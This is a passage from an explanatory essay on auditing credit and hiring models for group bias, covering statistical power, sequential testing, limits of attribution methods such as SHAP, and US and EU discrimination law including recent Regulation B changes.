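n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.55) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Because the difference is squared in the denominator, halving it roughly quadruples the number of people needed. Detecting a gap of 10 points takes about 380 people per group, and detecting a gap of 2.5 points takes about 6,260. A larger first group reduces the number of people the lender needs in the second, but only to about 780.

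Fixed thresholds cause the opposite problem. If a model approves half of each group and the lender samples 30 people from each, the second group's approval rate in the sample will be less than 80% of the first's about one time in five. A monitor that applied the four-fifths rule without a significance test would often raise false alarms for small groups.

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) replaces fixed thresholds with a standard large-sample test for big groups and a Bayesian method for small ones. Ferrara, whose thesis includes this work, defines a "no-power zone" in which the data are too few to reject the assumption of fairness. This is useful for a monitor because "no alert" can mean either that the groups fare equally or that the test had little chance of finding a difference. The monitor should report the smallest gap it could reliably have detected.

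### Repeated checks

A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm on a fair model one time in twenty. If the lender tests the model every month on new applicants, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹² = 46%. Testing several groups and several inputs raises that chance further. Adding each month's data to the old data and repeating the test does not solve the problem, because an ordinary test is valid only for a sample size chosen in advance.

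Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, solved this with a test that an auditor can check after every decision. The auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets that the model treats the groups differently. After seeing one new output from each group, the auditor updates the stake:

new stake = old stake × [1 + λ × (output for group 1 − output for group 0)]

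The auditor has to choose λ, the size and direction of the bet, before seeing the two outputs. If the groups have the same average output, the stake does not grow on average, however the auditor chooses λ. By Ville's inequality, the stake then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The auditor can therefore declare the model unfair when the stake reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm however long the monitoring lasts.

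With λ = 0.5, the stake grows by a factor of 1.5 each time the toy lender approves the group 1 member of a pair and refuses the group 0 member. This happens for 81% of pairs, so the stake reaches 20 after about ten pairs on average. For approval rates of 50% and 45%, the best constant bet is λ = 0.1, and the stake takes about 1,200 pairs on average to reach 20. In practice it takes longer because the auditor has to learn the best bet from the data.

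No two real groups have exactly the same average, so a test of exact equality will eventually reject almost any model. Chugg and colleagues therefore provide a version that tolerates differences up to a chosen size. The method can compare averages of any bounded quantity, so a lender could apply it to postcode's attribution score as well as to approvals. Such methods may be rare in practice. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) recommends them for continuous monitoring but uses simple thresholds in its own evaluation.

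### When group membership is not recorded

Tracking postcode's overall attribution doesn't require knowing anyone's race, but measuring a gap between racial groups does. Many companies don't have data on race, and some try to infer it from names or addresses. Errors in these inferences can make the measured gap too large or too small.

If the toy lender guesses each applicant's group and is wrong for a random 20% of people in each group, the measured gap falls from 0.48 to 0.29, because each guessed group contains some members of the other. If it instead guesses from postcode, putting everyone with P = 1 in group 1, its guesses are 90% accurate. But everyone placed in group 1 then scores 0.6 and everyone else scores 0, so the measured gap is 0.60. This overstates the true gap because the lender has defined the groups using the model's own proxy.

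A better approach would be to ask a random sample of applicants to state their group voluntarily, and to keep the answers from the people who make lending decisions. A fairly small sample is enough to find large gaps, but people who refuse to answer may differ from those who agree. The lender can also run counterfactual edits without knowing anyone's group. If changing a name or a postcode reverses many decisions, the reversals are worth investigating, although they do not measure the gap between real groups.

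A company can also monitor complaints. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) tests whether any group makes up a larger share of incoming reports than expected, and corrects for repeating the test after every report. Only people who file reports have to state their group, but the company needs a reliable estimate of each group's expected share. A group that is less willing to complain could also be treated badly without being flagged.

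### When decisions change the data

A lender learns whether people repay only if it gives them a loan. The toy lender approves only applicants with P = 1, so its repayment records contain nobody with P = 0. It can't tell whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so it can't compute equalized odds. If it retrains on its own borrowers, the new model can't learn how postcode relates to repayment, because postcode is the same for everyone in the data.

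In medicine, the decision can change the outcome. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) studies a model that predicts whether a patient will have to return to hospital within 30 days. Doctors might schedule follow-up appointments for the patients it rates as high-risk. Suppose 40 of 100 such patients would return without follow-up, and the appointments halve that number. A monitor would record only 20 returns, and the model would appear to exaggerate risk. If doctors followed the model's advice more often for one group than for another, the model might appear less accurate for that group even if its predictions were equally good for both.

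One solution is to make some decisions at random. The toy lender could approve a random 5% of the applicants it would normally refuse and count each of them 20 times, since each represents 20 similar people. The lender would lose money whenever these borrowers defaulted, and randomising would be harder to justify for medical treatment. Without randomising, whoever runs the monitor has to estimate how likely each person was to receive each decision, and assume that the data include everything that affected both the decision and the outcome. Every kind of person must also have some chance of receiving each decision. Feng and colleagues note that this condition is more likely to fail when the algorithm is accurate.

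Researchers compared several monitors in simulations where the model suddenly became less accurate. A monitor that ignored the effect of follow-up appointments raised an alarm fastest when risk changed for all patients, partly because the appointments had already made the model look worse, but it was among the slowest in other cases. Randomised data helped only when the change affected the treatment that doctors normally chose less often. Among the monitors that corrected for the effect of appointments, the most sensitive checked every subgroup for overconfident predictions. This suggests that checking subgroups can reveal a general decline sooner, although the simulations covered only one medical problem.

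Attribution scores do not use outcomes, so missing or altered outcomes do not directly distort them. But past decisions affect who applies again and what the next model learns, and both can change the scores.

### Faults found in real service

The best-documented success of an attribution monitor on a deployed model involved a data fault. In October 2019, a monitor at Google showed that one input had become much less important to a model that recommended content to billions of people a day, and the model's accuracy had fallen sharply. Taly and Sato explain that an infrastructure move had left the input missing in many cases. After an engineer retrained the model, two other inputs became more important and accuracy recovered. In a lending model, the same repair could increase bias if the inputs that gained importance were proxies for race, so the lender should compare groups again after retraining.

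There seems to be no comparable public case in which an attribution monitor detected bias against a group in a deployed system. Ghosh and colleagues tested FairCanary on synthetic data, and the Equal Treatment Inspector's published tests used synthetic and census data. Most evidence that deployed systems disadvantage particular groups comes from comparing outcomes, as Obermeyer and colleagues did for the hospital algorithm.

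*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) also worked this way, with 4.2 million job applications that 3.4 million people submitted to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The applicants had all played online games made by one company, pymetrics, which ran each applicant's results through a model to decide whether to recommend them. For each employer, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current employees from random people in the pymetrics database. A human was unlikely to consider applicants who were not recommended.

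The tools had passed earlier checks. Researchers at pymetrics had combined the results for all positions and found no gap large enough to prompt scrutiny under US employment guidelines. In a study that pymetrics funded, outside researchers had found that the seven models they inspected were constrained during training to avoid such gaps. Bommasani and colleagues got a similar result when they combined the positions. The models recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the usual warning level of 0.8.

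They then examined each position separately, as US guidelines normally require. They counted a position as having an adverse impact on a group if the group's recommendation rate was less than 80% of the most successful group's and the difference was statistically significant. After correcting for the number of positions tested, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of positions and against Asian applicants in 5.3%. Without the correction, the figures were 17.6% and 8.5%. The affected positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants and 14.7% of those from Asian applicants. If the models had recommended these applicants at the same rate as the most successful group, about 40,800 more applications would have gone forward.

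Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' own summary, explains how combining results across positions can hide racial bias. If a tool often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs, the two patterns can cancel out. Attribution scores can cancel out in the same way, because an input that helps a group in one job may hurt it in another. A monitor for a company that supplies hiring tools to many employers should therefore run separately for each position.

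Race was missing for about 60% of applicants, and Bommasani and colleagues did not try to guess it. They expect that they underestimated the number of affected people and positions. They probably did, because the tests had limited power. A position with the average number of applications and racial mix would have about 86 Black and 342 White applicants who had stated their race. With those numbers, a gap must be about 17 percentage points for a test to have an 80% chance of detecting it, even before correcting for multiple tests. But people who state their race may differ from those who do not, which could bias the measured gaps in either direction.

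The study also found that 4% of the people who applied to ten positions were recommended for none of them, more than would be expected if the decisions had been independent. No single employer could have seen this pattern.

Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of how well applicants would have done the jobs, so they could not tell whether the gaps were justified or whether a less discriminatory model would have worked as well. They also compared outcomes without tracing the gaps to particular games. Attributions for each position could have suggested which games to investigate.

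## How attribution scores go wrong

Attribution scores could help explain why a hiring tool recommends fewer Black applicants for a job, but they can mislead even when everyone agrees on the causal graph and the value function. A single score cannot describe everything a complicated model does with an input, and most software only estimates that score.

### One score for opposite behaviour

Suppose a lender scores people on income alone. Because income is the only input, its Shapley value is the applicant's score minus the average score in the reference data. An applicant who earns $50,000 wants to know whether a small raise would improve her score. Half the people in the reference data earn between $45,000 and $55,000, with incomes spread evenly over that range. The table shows four possible lenders.

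| Lender | Score between $45,000 and $55,000 | Average score of everyone else | Attribution for the applicant's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rises from 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | Falls from 0.7 to 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | Stays at 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | Rises from 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.6 | 0 |

The applicant scores 0.6 with every lender. A raise would help her with the first lender, hurt her with the second and make no difference with the third, yet her income has the same attribution with all three. The fourth lender treats her exactly as the first does, but her income's attribution is zero because the fourth gives higher scores to people who earn much more or much less than she does.

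Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem is general. Their theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A complete method is one that satisfies the efficiency axiom. A method is linear if, whenever a model simply adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. The proof works like this:

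1. Pick an input and any behaviour near the applicant, such as a rising output.
2. Pick any attribution score for that input.
3. Build a model that behaves this way near the applicant, and adjust its outputs further away until the input gets the chosen score.
4. Build a second model with the same score and the opposite behaviour near the applicant.

Anyone who sees only the score has to treat the two models alike. If they answer "rising" 70% of the time, they are right about the first model 70% of the time and about the second 30% of the time, which is no better than they could do by guessing without the score.

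The theorem requires reference data that include values outside the neighbourhood in question, because otherwise there is nothing to adjust. The input must also take more than a few values, and the family of possible models must be rich enough to combine the chosen local behaviour with simple bent lines elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size can do this but linear models cannot, so the theorem doesn't apply to the toy lender's formula.

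The theorem is about the worst case, and attributions might work better on the models that banks train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 test cases per dataset, they changed one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether attributions could predict which way the output moved, and whether it was unusually sensitive to that input. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all the experiments. On tables, plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better. LIME fits a simple linear model to the outputs for random variations on one case. On images, every method was about as good as guessing.

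These experiments test small changes, whereas SHAP compares a person with a whole reference population, so the poor results are not very surprising. The results also don't invalidate Lundberg's division of a group gap, because its parts add up by arithmetic. But a common way of reading the scores is mistaken. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the measured survival benefit. A bank would make the same mistake if it took an input's near-zero score as proof that changing the input would not affect the applicant.

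### Asking the model directly

The lender can find out whether a raise would help the applicant by changing her income in the model's input and running the model again. The theorem does not rule this out, because the lender observes the model's behaviour instead of inferring it from a summary.

Bilodeau and colleagues worked out how many runs such a test needs. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the output moves by at least ε when an input changes by up to δ. The auditor tries n random values of the input and raises an alarm if any of them moves the output far enough. If the output never changes faster than L per unit of input, a change that matters cannot be a very narrow spike, so random values soon find it. The test never raises a false alarm, and its chance of detecting a real effect is

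1 − [1 − 2ε/(Lδ)]ⁿ

For a 1% change in output, a 5% change in input and L = 1, each run has a 40% chance of finding the effect, and there is a 92% chance that at least one of five runs finds it.

The number of model runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that can change together. For ten pixels that might contain a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs give a detection rate of over 90%. An auditor who already suspects the watermark can remove it and check whether the output changes. Direct queries are therefore best for testing a specific suspicion, though attributions may still help to suggest one.

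### The pensioner aged 20

Direct queries, like marginal scores, can ask a model about people who do not exist. Suppose half of a lender's applicants are 20 years old without a pension and score 0.6, and the other half are 70 years old with a pension and score 0.4. To compute marginal scores for a 70-year-old pensioner, the software also needs the model's output for a pensioner aged 20, written u, and for a 70-year-old without a pension, written w. The training data contain neither kind of person, so nothing in the data determines u or w. But the scores depend on them:

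φ_age = −0.05 + 0.25 × (w − u)

φ_pension = −0.05 + 0.25 × (u − w)

| Model | u | w | Score for age | Score for pension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only age | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.10 | 0 |
| Uses only pension status | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Behaves erratically on unseen combinations | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | −0.30 |

For each real applicant, all three models give the same score. In the last one, being 70 appears to raise the applicant's score considerably, even though 70-year-olds score lower than 20-year-olds. Rozenfeld, whose example is a child under 16 with a driving licence, notes that this problem affects any measure that shuffles inputs. That includes the influence measure of Datta and colleagues.

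The counterargument is that these queries still describe the function the model computes. The first two models do differ, and the difference matters if the law restricts the use of age. It would also affect the first applicant to break the pattern, such as a 70-year-old with no pension. An auditor who examined only common combinations could not tell the two models apart.

This defends the scores in the first two rows well, but the score in the third less well. In the third row, u and w are arbitrary results of fitting that could change the next time the lender trains the model, and they show little about how the model treats current applicants. An auditor can at least check how many of the combinations used to compute a score resemble real applicants.

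### When methods disagree

People who use attributions often see conflicting results. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One described a loan denial in which bankruptcy counted towards the denial according to one explanation and against it according to another. In a separate online study of 24 data scientists, in 86% of responses, people either resolved such conflicts with an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve them.

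Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four datasets. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports a median rank correlation below 0.5 between methods that people treat as interchangeable. A correlation of 1 means that two methods rank the inputs in the same order.

Much of this disagreement occurs without an error in either method. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that plain gradients and SHAP measure different things and so should not be expected to agree. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement to how a method fills in unknown inputs and how it treats the joint effects of interacting inputs. Correlated inputs can cause disagreement even without interactions, as when one method gave A a score of 0 for the toy lender and another gave it 0.12. Conflicting scores indicate instability only if both calculations were supposed to measure the same quantity.

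### Different models, same decisions

Attributions can also change when a lender keeps the same attribution method but replaces the model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) uses 20 datasets to compare models that make the same prediction for the same person. In 76.8% of comparisons, the models differed on at least one of the three most important inputs, and in 8.0% they had none of the three in common. For 200 people in census data, logistic regression and a tree-based model predicted the same income class, but their top three inputs differed in 99.5% of cases. Sex could be in the top three for only one model, so a reviewer might flag that model and pass the other.

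The top three can differ only because third and fourth place are nearly tied, so the 76.8% sounds worse than it is. The paper also traces the differences to the models themselves, so the scores may be correct for each model. But an auditor who cannot obtain the deployed model and studies an equally accurate substitute may reach the wrong conclusion about the influence of sex.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. One good model may rely more on age and another equally good model more on pension status. A ranking that is faithful to each model would then differ between them, so it would not be stable. The only way to avoid this conflict is to leave the two inputs unranked, which makes the ranking incomplete.

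A monitor that compares attribution rankings before and after retraining could therefore raise an alert because age and pension status had swapped places, even though no current applicant's score had changed. The sum of the two features' attribution scores is more stable, at −0.10 for all three models in the pension example.

### Running the same calculation twice

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, got different explanations for the same person using the same model and method. They computed each explanation five times, using a new random sample of 100 people from the training data as the reference data each time. SHAP's own tutorials often use samples of this size. The table shows the results for the type of neural network whose top-three lists changed most.

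| Dataset | People | Pairs of runs with different top inputs | People whose top input differed in at least one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 198 | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 79 | 5.9% | 11.4% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 9,000 | 42.9% | 67.7% |

Attribution scores could vary widely even when the network's prediction was confident. For one German applicant, to whom the network gave a 94% probability of being a bad risk, the score for existing credits ranged from 0.004 to 0.084, and its rank varied between second and eleventh. This case was extreme, but the top three features were stable for the typical applicant in that dataset.

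The scores usually changed little, but several inputs often had similar scores, so small errors were enough to reorder them. Larger samples helped. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the share of pairs with different top-three lists fell from 49% with samples of 100 people to 19% with samples of 1,600. But even with samples of 100, computing one set of explanations for this dataset took about 24 hours on a powerful graphics processor.

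The shortcut of replacing the training data with 100 typical profiles makes repeated runs agree much more closely, but their shared result may differ from the one the full data gives. For a decision tree on the same credit data, the top three features differed from those computed with the full training data in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% for random samples of 100 people.

Averaging over many applicants does not remove this error if every explanation uses the same random sample. In a sample of 100 of the toy lender's applicants, usually 40 to 60 have P = 1, so postcode's score for an applicant with P = 1 is between 0.24 and 0.36 instead of exactly 0.30. The error is the same for everyone, so averaging over 10,000 people leaves it unchanged. Comparing groups removes it, because the error shifts both groups' averages equally and postcode's share of the gap is still 0.48. This works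 for formulas that add up their inputs, but interactions between inputs can make the error differ between groups.

A monitor that uses the same reference sample every month repeats any error in that sample, so the sample should be large. A small sample is riskier when the outcome is rare. Only 6.7% of the people in Give Me Some Credit had serious payment problems, so a sample of 100 would contain about seven of them on average but could easily contain three or eleven. *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models* (2022) recommends including more of the rare cases. That reduces the variation but changes what the scores mean, because they compare a person with an artificial population in which payment problems are common.

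### Less accurate explanations for some groups

A monitor that compares groups also needs explanations that are equally accurate for each group. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured fidelity, which is how often a simple explanatory model gives the same yes-or-no answer as the model it is meant to explain. They used LIME to explain a neural network that predicted which law students would pass the bar exam. Fidelity for the racial group with the lowest score was 21.4 percentage points below the average. For a network that predicted income, fidelity for men and women differed by 20.6 points. The gaps were below 3 points for networks that predicted reoffending or deaths in intensive care, and for logistic regression on all four datasets.

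Such errors can hide bias. Balagopalan and colleagues proved that the gap between groups in the explanations differs from the model's real gap by exactly the difference between the groups' average errors. If explanations understated the scores of the toy lender's group 1 by 0.10 on average and were correct for group 0, the gap would appear to be 0.38 instead of 0.48.

Balagopalan and colleagues found no fidelity gap for SHAP when it used every input, because its scores always add up to the model's output. That is not very reassuring, since the scores of the four income-based lenders added up too. Gaps appeared when the researchers kept only some of the inputs, as people often do to make explanations readable.

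In *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) used tests that do not rely on the sum. In one, they added noise to the inputs rated unimportant by an explanation and measured how far the prediction moved. Across several such tests, gaps in explanation quality between groups were more likely with SHAP and integrated gradients than with some other methods, and more likely when the model was complex and non-linear.

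The evidence is mixed on whether small group size causes these gaps. The worst-served group in Balagopalan and colleagues' study was not always a minority. Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024) tested possible causes with LIME on simulated data in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*. When the model did not use group membership, raising the disadvantaged group's share of the training data from 5% to 50% left the fidelity gap at about 0.2 points. The gap reached 4.5 points when the training data left out part of that group's range, and 27.6 points when an input had a different relationship with the outcome in each group.

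Suppose that income predicts repayment differently for recent immigrants. A model trained mainly on other people may judge them badly, and its explanations may also be least accurate for them. The monitor would then work least well for the people the model was most likely to misjudge. Mhasawade and colleagues found smaller gaps in explanation accuracy between groups when the model received group membership and the outcome depended on it. A lender that withholds a protected attribute may therefore get explanations that are less evenly accurate across groups.

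Text classifiers show similar differences. In *Gender Bias in Explainability*, Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) tested six attribution methods on five older language models, mostly with pairs of sentences that differed only in words such as "he" and "she". They measured whether the explanations identified the words that mattered to the model, how much the explanations changed when the input changed slightly, and how easy they were to read. Of 5,040 combinations of dataset, model, method, measure and training run, 72.4% showed a statistically significant difference between male and female sentences. In 54.8%, the difference was also at least a fifth of a standard deviation, conventionally a small effect. The differences persisted when the researchers trained models from scratch on balanced data.

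These results probably overstate the problem for a lender. In two of the four datasets, the task was to identify gender, so the model had to treat "he" and "she" differently. On criminal records, where gender mattered less to the prediction, the differences were less common, but 45% of the tests of sensitivity to small changes still showed a difference of at least a fifth of a standard deviation. A lender should therefore measure the quality of its explanations separately for each group before using them to compare groups.

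All these errors can arise when everyone is honest. But a party that controls the model or the audit data can also deliberately make attribution scores look benign, as Popoola and Sheppard (2026) discuss in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. An auditor therefore needs independent access to both the model and the data.

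## From an attribution score to a finding of discrimination

Even an accurate, untampered attribution score does not show that a bank discriminated. Suppose the toy lender, which scores applicants with S = 0.6 × P, refuses someone with P = 0, and postcode gets an attribution score of −0.30. To call this discrimination, an auditor has to establish everything in the left-hand column of the table.

| Step | What attribution contributes | What else the auditor needs |
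|---|---|---|
| The score is accurate | Repeated runs show how much it varies | Access to the deployed model and its reference data |
| The model uses postcode | A clearly non-zero marginal score shows that it does | Edited applications, to see which decisions change |
| Postcode stands in for group membership | Scores that differ between groups are a clue | Group labels, and outcomes within each group |
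| Using postcode disadvantages a group | Lundberg's method gives postcode's share of the gap | Actual decisions, and a model without postcode for comparison |
| The bank has no adequate justification | Nothing | Evidence about repayment, the bank's aims and the alternatives |

An auditor who is 90% sure of each of the five steps, assuming the earlier ones hold, should be only 59% sure of the conclusion, because 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59.

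Correlation with group membership is not enough to make postcode a stand-in for group, since legitimate inputs can be correlated with it too. It helps to check whether the input still predicts the outcome within each group. The toy bank's past loan officers scored applicants purely by group, so postcode could not predict their scores within either group, and it helped the new model only by indicating which group an applicant belonged to. Engine size, by contrast, should predict accidents among men and among women separately. Many real inputs will predict the outcome partly by indicating group and partly within each group.

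Justification is harder still. Data can show how much postcode improves predictions of repayment, but not how much improvement would justify a given gap.

### What the law requires

US law recognises two main kinds of discrimination claim. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that disadvantages a group without adequate justification. EU law similarly distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination, but treats intent differently.

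| | Disparate treatment (US) | Disparate impact (US) | Direct discrimination (EU) | Indirect discrimination (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Necessary, though openly using race can establish it | Unnecessary | Unnecessary | Unnecessary |
| Who must be worse off | One person is enough | A group | One person is enough | A group |
| Possible defence | Very limited | A business need that no less discriminatory practice would meet | Only exceptions set out in legislation | A legitimate aim, pursued by appropriate and necessary means |

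The classic disparate-impact case is *Griggs v. Duke Power*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1971. Duke Power required a high-school diploma or certain test scores for its better jobs. These requirements excluded far more Black applicants than White ones, and the company could not show that the requirements were related to the work. The plaintiffs did not have to prove that the company was using diplomas as a stand-in for race.

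For disparate treatment, the reason for using an input matters, and attribution can't reveal it. Postcode gets the same score whether a manager chose it to keep out group 0 or the fitting procedure found it useful. Design documents and emails are better evidence of the reason. A bank that learns from its monitor that postcode tracks race, and keeps using it, has not necessarily acted with intent. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney*, a 1979 case on the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, the Supreme Court held that discriminatory intent means acting because of the harm to a group, not merely in spite of it.

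### US lending rules since 2025

In April 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14281 made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The order can change what agencies enforce, but it can't repeal a statute. The Supreme Court has held that the main federal employment and housing laws allow disparate-impact claims, so private plaintiffs can still bring them.

Lending law has changed more. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending, and a federal agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), writes its rules, known as Regulation B. These rules had referred to an "effects test", meaning disparate impact, since 1977, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, a critical account from the National Consumer Law Center. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published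 in April, removed that language and states that the Act does not provide for the test. *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), a summary by the law firm Venable, gives 21 July 2026 as the effective date and notes that the agency had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement.

Under the new rule, a neutral input is unlawful only if it works as a proxy "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" based on a protected characteristic. A statistical scoring system may not use any protected attribute as a variable except age. The toy lender that closed its gap by subtracting 0.48 × A would therefore break the rule.

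An attribution score can differ from a legal test, as in the case of age. Under Regulation B, a sound scoring system may use age but must not give older applicants a negative value compared with the most favoured younger group. A monitor usually compares them with the average applicant instead. If age adds 0.02 to the scores of people aged 62 or over and 0.10 to those of people in their forties, the monitor shows a positive contribution for the older group even though the lender has broken the rule.

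The CFPB based its decision mainly on the wording of the Act. The employment law bans practices that "otherwise adversely affect" someone's status as an employee, which refers to consequences, and the Act has no such phrase. Opponents pointed to a 1976 Senate report that allowed courts and agencies to consider the effects of a lender's practices. They also pointed out that the housing law's section on property loans has no wording about effects either, yet the Supreme Court held in 2015 that it covers disparate impact. The CFPB replied that other parts of the housing law do refer to effects, and that one of its exemptions would be pointless without disparate-impact liability. The distinction is reasonable, but the agency accepts that courts have the final say on what the Act means.

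Two lawsuits now challenge the rule. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed one on 29 October (Rouzer 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* identifies this suit as the second.

For now, the rule's effect depends on the credit product. *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026), a post on the law-firm blog Consumer Finance Monitor, points out that home lenders still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. The rule matters most for credit cards, car loans, personal loans and some business credit, though state laws may allow such claims there too.

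The rule also leaves some doubt about monitoring. Several commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders may still estimate applicants' race to check their own compliance, and the agency declined to add anything. Others warned that intent is especially hard to prove when an AI model makes the decision. The agency answered that proxies and pretexts remain unlawful, and that any remaining gap in protection was Congress's choice.

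### Direct effects and disparate treatment

Direct and indirect causal effects do not match the legal categories of discrimination, even for the toy lender. Rajamanickam, whose mortgage study split a racial gap in denials into these effects, argues that the direct effect is disparate treatment and the indirect effect is disparate impact. If this were right, a monitor could almost calculate a legal finding.

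Suppose the bank chose postcode to keep out group 0. The direct effect is zero because the formula ignores A, yet this is disparate treatment even under the narrower 2026 rule. Now suppose the bank had no such aim, and an auditor has everyone's score and group but not their postcodes. With no intermediate variable in the data, the whole gap of 0.48 counts as a direct effect, although the bank never used group membership.

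Indirect effects do not match disparate impact either. An effect that runs through income may be justified, and therefore lawful. If group and postcode are related only through a common cause, the gap is a spurious effect and the indirect effect is zero, but the formula disadvantages group 0 just as much. A disparate-impact claim depends on whether the bank's practice causes the disparity, not on whether race causes people's postcodes.

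A direct effect comes closest to a finding of discrimination when the auditor knows every input to the model. It then means that the model uses the protected attribute itself, which is strong evidence of disparate treatment. Rajamanickam's study instead examined lenders' past decisions from incomplete records. Its account of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act predates the April 2026 rule, but the Fair Housing Act still covers the home loans in the study.

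### Reasons for refusing credit

US lenders must also tell refused applicants the main reasons for the refusal, and attribution scores are an obvious way to identify those reasons. The *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024), from the Justice Department and other agencies, records the CFPB's position that the reasons must be accurate and specific even when the model is complex or opaque. The 2026 rule did not amend the section of Regulation B that requires these notices.

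The official commentary on Regulation B describes two acceptable methods for selecting the reasons for a denial based on a credit score. Both pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below a comparison group, which is either all applicants or those who only just passed. The choice of group can change the reasons, much as the choice of reference data changes a Shapley value.

The lender that uses S = 0.6 × P + 0.2 × I, where I = 1 means a high income, approves scores above 0.5, so it refuses someone with P = 0 and I = 0. Compared with the average for all applicants, 60% of whom have high incomes, this person loses 0.30 for postcode and 0.12 for income. Compared with applicants who only just pass, who have P = 1 and I = 0, the person loses 0.60 for postcode and nothing for income. The second comparison is more useful because a higher income alone would not have secured the loan.

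The applicant would not learn from either answer that postcode is correlated with group membership. The commentary does not require a lender to explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant.

### State rules on hiring tools

Several states have gone in the opposite direction from the federal government. California's civil rights regulations have covered automated hiring tools since October 2025. They define a proxy as a characteristic closely correlated with a protected one, so an input can be a proxy even if nobody intended it to be. Evidence of whether an employer tested for bias can matter to a claim or a defence. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and from using postcodes as a proxy for protected classes.

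PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) links these developments to the study of pymetrics hiring models by Bommasani and colleagues. The article describes the Black and Asian applicants who lost out as "qualified", but the study could not establish that. The study therefore supports a finding of disadvantage but leaves open whether the disadvantage was justified.

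### European law

Direct discrimination in the EU does not require intent, so using a proxy can sometimes count as direct discrimination. In *Dekker* (1990), the EU's Court of Justice held that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination, since an employer can refuse only women for that reason.

*CHEZ* (2015) is closer to the toy lender. A Bulgarian electricity company mounted meters six to seven metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district, and much lower elsewhere. The Court held that this was direct discrimination if the company did it for reasons related to ethnic origin. Otherwise it could still be indirect discrimination, unless the company could justify it. A causal graph would show the same path from ethnicity through district to meter height for both kinds of discrimination, so we could not use path-specific effects to tell them apart.

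An opaque model can also hurt its owner's case in court. In *Danfoss* (1989), women earned less on average under a pay system that nobody outside the company could understand. The Court held that the employer then had to prove the system did not discriminate. An attribution might help a claimant raise a suspicion of discrimination, or help a company answer one.

EU data protection law separately gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused someone a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that such a person is entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the company actually used their data to reach the result. Handing over a complicated formula is not enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the result may be. If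 the company claims that the details are a trade secret, a regulator or court has to see them and balance the competing interests.

For the toy lender, a counterfactual edit would meet this need more directly than a Shapley value. The bank could tell the refused applicant that having P = 1 would have raised the score from 0 to 0.6. As in the US, that answer would be accurate but would not reveal the connection with group membership.

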